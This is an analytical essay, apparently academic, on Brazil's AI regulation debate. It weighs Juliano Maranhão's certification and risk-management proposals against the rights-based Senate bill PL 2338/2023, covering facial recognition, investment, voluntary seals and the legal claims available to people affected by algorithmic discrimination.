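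The 2023 text gives voluntary codes a smaller role. Under article 30, joining a code may indicate good faith, and the regulator takes membership into account when setting administrative penalties. Membership does not count under the article as evidence that a company took particular measures, and the liability chapter does not mention codes.

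## Should the law rest on individual rights or on risk management?

Both sides in the Brazilian debate want companies to manage the risks of AI. They disagree about whether the law should compel companies to do so and whether it should give new legal claims to the people a system harms.

### The proposal for PL 21/2020

Maranhão and colleagues proposed the seal that could serve as evidence in court as part of a wider plan to regulate AI through risk management. Their proposal is undated, but it cites Brazil's startup law of 1 June 2021, so they finished it after that. They probably finished it before the Commission of Jurists started work in 2022, because the commission's task was to replace PL 21/2020 rather than amend it.

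Under the proposal, a company would have to set up and document risk governance before putting a high-risk system into use. It would analyse the likely impacts, including those of misuse, and control its training and test data to prevent discriminatory bias. It would also keep automatic logs and test for accuracy and security. These duties would apply throughout the system's life.

A system could be designated high-risk only if it endangered civil liberties and fundamental rights. Fundamental rights would therefore help determine which companies had the heavier duties, but the chapters give the people who hold those rights no new claim against a company.

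They do provide an online platform for complaints about abusive uses of AI, run by a self-regulatory institution that AI companies would form and the science ministry would recognise. Independent analysts from consumer bodies, the press, technology companies, universities, government and NGOs would decide the complaints. The clause lists no remedies, so it is unclear whether the analysts could make an employer reopen a job application. It also refers to risks or harm to "users". The user of a hiring filter is the employer, so a strict reading could exclude the applicant.

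Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota Técnica* (2021) criticised PL 21/2020 for relying on weakly binding principles that nobody would enforce or supervise. The proposal addresses part of this criticism by making governance of high-risk systems compulsory, but its chapters contain no penalties.

### Facial recognition

Maranhão later explained the commission's draft in an interview with the University of São Paulo's news service. India Education Diary published the interview in English as *Facial recognition is a controversial topic in a bill to regulate AI*. He described the draft as risk-based, and the published interview does not mention the rights in the draft's second chapter.

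Maranhão said that AI can reproduce structural discrimination from its data, and that it identifies Black people less accurately than white people and women less accurately than men. He apparently added that Black people accounted for 80% of the errors in early searches for wanted people, but the translation is garbled at this point.

His remedy was governance, meaning technical and organisational procedures that reduce a system's risks. He did not want the statute to describe these procedures in detail, because today's best practice may soon become outdated. The law would require organisations to follow best practice for each risk, and sectors that use AI intensively would have their own codes of conduct.

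Facial recognition was one of the topics the commission discussed most. Maranhão said that the draft treated it as an intolerable risk only when it operates in real time in public spaces. He gave mass surveillance as the reason. Cameras would recognise and track people who were not suspected of anything, which could stop them moving about freely. Other uses, such as identifying fugitives and suspects, could count as high-risk and remain legal.

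Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights organisations, wanted a stricter rule. At a Senate hearing on 2 July 2024, recorded in Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), she asked for a ban on live facial recognition in public spaces, with no exceptions for public security or criminal justice. She said the technology worked poorly and reinforced discrimination against Black people and the urban poor. Bianca Berti of Transparência Brasil, an organisation that monitors government, also wanted a ban on police use. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, said he had narrowed the wording but also accommodated a technical request from the Ministry of Justice.

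If the problem with facial recognition is error, risk management can help, since a developer can improve the data and an officer can check a match before stopping anyone. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) cites research in which some systems had error rates ten to a hundred times higher for Black, Indigenous and Asian people than for white people. Suppose such a system wrongly matches one in 100,000 white people. If 200,000 white people and 200,000 Black people walk past its camera, it would wrongly flag 2 of the white people and 20 to 200 of the Black people.

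Closing that gap would remove the discrimination but not the surveillance, because looking for one fugitive in a crowd means scanning everyone in it. Maranhão's own reason for the ban therefore also counts against exceptions for the police. In slides on the Câmara dos Deputados website, Pablo Nunes of the research centre CESeC counts 442 facial recognition projects in Brazil, which could be monitoring 87 million people. He adds that studies from 2025 still found bias despite technical progress.

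### The argument of the 2024 slides

Maranhão (2024) criticised the bill's model directly in *Estado, Direito e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, a set of slides for a Senate seminar. The slides are in bullet points, so readers have to infer most of the reasoning that connects them.

Maranhão begins with three "vices" inherited from the modern state, each a way of making conduct compulsory: intervening from outside, imposing normative expectations, and acting in the name of individual rights.

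He argues against outside intervention by noting that binding rules also come from contracts in the international market, certification schemes, international bodies and the terms of use of digital platforms. He presumably means that the state is not the only body that can make companies behave, and perhaps not the best placed to do so. A bank that buys a scoring model can require bias tests by contract, but the loan applicant is not a party to that contract and would have trouble enforcing it. Guedes objected more broadly at the hearing that principles and private codes of good conduct were no longer enough to prevent harms that AI was already causing.

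A normative expectation is one that people keep even when someone violates it. If a lender discriminates, for example, people conclude that the lender was wrong, not the rule. Maranhão's example is a pair of Supreme Court cases, ADPF 403 and ADI 5527, on whether judges may block WhatsApp. Judges had blocked it for failing to hand over messages that the company said were unreadable because of its encryption. The slide cites only the cases and his own article, but the point is probably that a legal command achieves little when the technology prevents anyone from obeying it.

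Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, raised a related worry at the hearing. He said the draft included a ten-year guarantee, although some systems change daily, and that an explanation that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. Still, the WhatsApp cases are a poor guide to biased lending, because a lender can comply by rerunning its model without postcodes, even if that costs it money. Guedes also pointed out that the draft allowed for updates to the list of high-risk uses.

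Maranhão's example of individual rights is copyright, not discrimination. He quotes a line about independent journalism being vital to democracy and cites his own article on the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. These references suggest he sees the press as a public good and thinks private claims by copyright holders may be the wrong way to protect it.

Part of this argument applies to discrimination too, since one applicant cannot see a pattern across thousands of refusals. Berti's figures come from a 2020 survey by Transparência Brasil and Northwestern University of AI tools in Brazilian government, mostly at the federal level. For 56% of the tools, nobody had considered possible bias during development and use, and 47% had no measure of effectiveness. Individual lawsuits would correct this slowly, while a general duty to test would cover every tool. But the figures also count against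 relying on voluntary measures, because those agencies could have tested for bias without any new law. A separate bill, PL 846/2026, would create a law on AI governance in the public sector, according to Senado Notícias.

Maranhão then describes PL 2338/2023 as the "traditional model", in which the state imposes risk-management rules on all sectors from outside, backed by sanctions, in the name of a list of individual rights that "affected persons" hold against suppliers and operators. This summary fits the bill's structure but omits the parts closest to his own model. The lawyers' institute IAB noted that the July 2024 text also included codes of conduct and self-regulation. Oliveira Neto, in a dissertation in the University of Brasília's repository, rated PL 2338/2023, but not PL 21/2020, as compatible with his version of responsive regulation. In responsive regulation, the state starts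 with persuasion and turns to penalties if persuasion fails, so "traditional" seems too simple a label for the bill.

Maranhão finally asks what Brazil's strategy is for entering the AI market and how a law can get companies to commit to responsible risk management. He had asked his panel much the same question about commitment in 2022. For the market strategy, he proposes rules that encourage innovation and remove obstacles to investment. To get companies to commit, he proposes voluntary private certification that the state validates, with a "responsible AI" seal.

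The slides offer this as an "alternative or preparatory regulation", so he may have been open to a fuller law later. But Cristina Godoy, a law scholar at the University of São Paulo, told Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) that continued uncertainty about regulation could harm citizens.

The PL 21/2020 proposal made governance compulsory for high-risk systems, with a seal to help companies prove that they had complied. But the slides mention only the voluntary part. Maranhão may have changed his mind about compulsion, or he may have left it out of a short presentation.

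### Investment and the cost of rules

Maranhão spoke about investment at the hearing of 2 July 2024. A bad connection left gaps in the Senado Federal transcript, but his main complaint is clear. He said he had pressed the commission hard for a chapter on promoting AI, but it had not included one. On this point at least, he disagreed with the joint draft.

A later Senate version had listed eleven measures to encourage innovation, but only three remained by the time of the hearing, mainly regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new products) and support for small and medium-sized companies. Maranhão thought this was far too little, since large models need heavy investment. He wanted public funds for big projects, partnerships between the state and companies, and easier rules for government purchases of AI. He also thought Brazil could supply clean energy to the industry and lead in language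 models for Portuguese.

One of his complaints is somewhat relevant to discrimination, though he did not mention discrimination in the recorded parts of his speech. The PL 21/2020 proposal would have let a public fund for collective rights pay for research into trustworthy AI, including measures against discrimination. The Senate had dropped a provision directing the same fund towards AI, which he called a step backwards. He said the money could pay for systems that narrow the information gap between consumers and companies. Such a tool might help a borrower who was refused a loan, though he did not give that example.

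Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) reject the prediction that regulation kills innovation, and argue that its purpose is to drive responsible innovation. Mendes had been the commission's rapporteur, so she is partly defending her own work. The article does not quite address Maranhão's complaint at the hearing that the draft did too little to promote AI. A law could give people rights against discrimination and also fund research.

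Jean Paul Neumann of Assespro, a federation of technology companies, argued that the rules themselves were a burden. He predicted that governance could cost more than the AI project it covered, and that small companies would suffer most. According to a European Commission study of the EU's AI law, cited by Guedes, 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. Companies with existing duties would have almost no extra costs, and others would pay 5% to 10% more. Neumann gave no cost figures, and Guedes's are forecasts for a different law, so the cost of the Brazilian bill remains uncertain.

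### Does Maranhão reject rights against discrimination?

Maranhão would probably leave individual claims to existing law and use the AI law to encourage good risk management. In his slides, he objects to building AI regulation on a list of individual rights, but he does not argue that victims of discrimination should go without a remedy. The PL 21/2020 proposal requires codes of conduct to cover non-discrimination. In an article with Almada, he tried to make fuller use of the protections already in the LGPD. *Inteligência artificial, credit scoring e proteção de dados* (Maranhão and Campos, 2023) also approaches credit scoring through data protection.

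A weakness of that position is that the gaps he and Almada found in the LGPD would remain at a company that never applied for a seal. One of those gaps is the lack of review when a human makes a decision based on a machine's recommendation.

Maranhão's later contribution to the debate on the bill was about copyright. The electronics industry association Abinee (2025) lists him among the speakers at a Chamber hearing on generative AI on 2 September 2025. *IA Generativa e Direitos Autorais*, his slides for the Chamber, includes both fair payment for authors and room for innovation among the aims of public policy. So he can doubt that individual rights are a good basis for regulation and still want the law to benefit the people who hold them.

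### The case for and against certification

Certification has a clear advantage over individual claims because a certifier can examine a lender's results for all its applicants before anyone sues. Industry standards can also be quick to write. Marcos Ferrari of Conexis, which represents telecoms operators, told the hearing that his sector needs about four months for a self-regulatory code, while some agency rules take more than two years.

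A seal could also influence buyers. A bank choosing between two scoring models might prefer the certified one, because the bank could be liable for the model's mistakes. That would give the developer a reason to test for bias without waiting for a regulator.

A voluntary scheme attracts the companies most likely to pass. A lender that suspects its model is biased has a good reason not to apply. Its customers will not put much pressure on it either, since few people choose a loan by the quality of the scoring software. Job applicants can hardly avoid every employer without a seal. One of Ferrari's examples of successful self-regulation was Não Me Perturbe, a register for people who do not want sales calls. People on the register notice when a company breaks the rules, but someone refused a loan or a job cannot tell from the refusal whether it was biased.

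Certifiers also have a conflict of interest if they are paid by the companies they certify, because a strict certifier may lose clients. State validation could reduce this problem. Under the PL 21/2020 proposal, the authorities would accredit the bodies that supervise codes of conduct and publish the approved seals. But to police lax certifiers, the authorities would probably need to inspect systems themselves and withdraw seals. The more they did so, the closer the scheme would come to the outside intervention that Maranhão criticises.

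The Senate's text had already moved partway toward Maranhão's position. The researcher André Fernandes told Brasil de Fato that much of it had changed from binding rules to "good practices". He considered these important but wanted stronger governance because there were so many cases of harm.

### Claims against ordinary and certified systems

The Senate's text combines the two approaches by making some rights depend on a system's risk class. This is why Guedes wanted credit scoring back on the high-risk list. She argued that people need credit to exercise many other rights, and that research had shown the potential for discrimination. Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the hearing, replied that credit was a matter for the sector, which would have to shut down without it. He did not explain why a high-risk label, which allows the use, would stop anyone from lending.

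The table compares what a person could claim under the Senate's text with what she could claim if Brazil had only a voluntary seal and its existing laws.

| Claim | Ordinary system, Senate's text | Certified high-risk system, Senate's text | Voluntary seal and existing law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction of unlawful or abusive bias | Yes | Yes | No separate right, but the LGPD forbids discriminatory processing |
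| Explanation | Under the LGPD, if the decision was fully automated | Yes | Under the LGPD, if the decision was fully automated |
| Review | Under the LGPD, not necessarily by a human | Yes, by a human | Under the LGPD, not necessarily by a human |
| Compensation | Yes, with possible reversal of the burden of proof | Yes, with possible reversal of the burden of proof | Yes, and a judge may shift the burden of proof |

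A refused loan applicant would have all the claims in the first column, even if the lender had a seal. A job applicant rejected by a certified high-risk filter would keep the stronger rights in the second column, because they depend on the filter's risk class, not its certificate.

Risk management can also make rights easier to use. The draft before the July hearing provided for a public database of AI systems. Berti wanted it to show each system's purpose, statistical model, inputs, outputs, influence on the final decision and test results, for high-risk private systems and every government system. A rejected job applicant could then learn that a filter uses gaps in employment without first having to get an explanation from the employer.

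The Chamber is considering a similar combination outside PL 2338/2023. In June 2026 its science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill would give people a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits to combat algorithmic discrimination. Because it protects consumers, it would probably cover someone refused a loan but might not cover a rejected job applicant.
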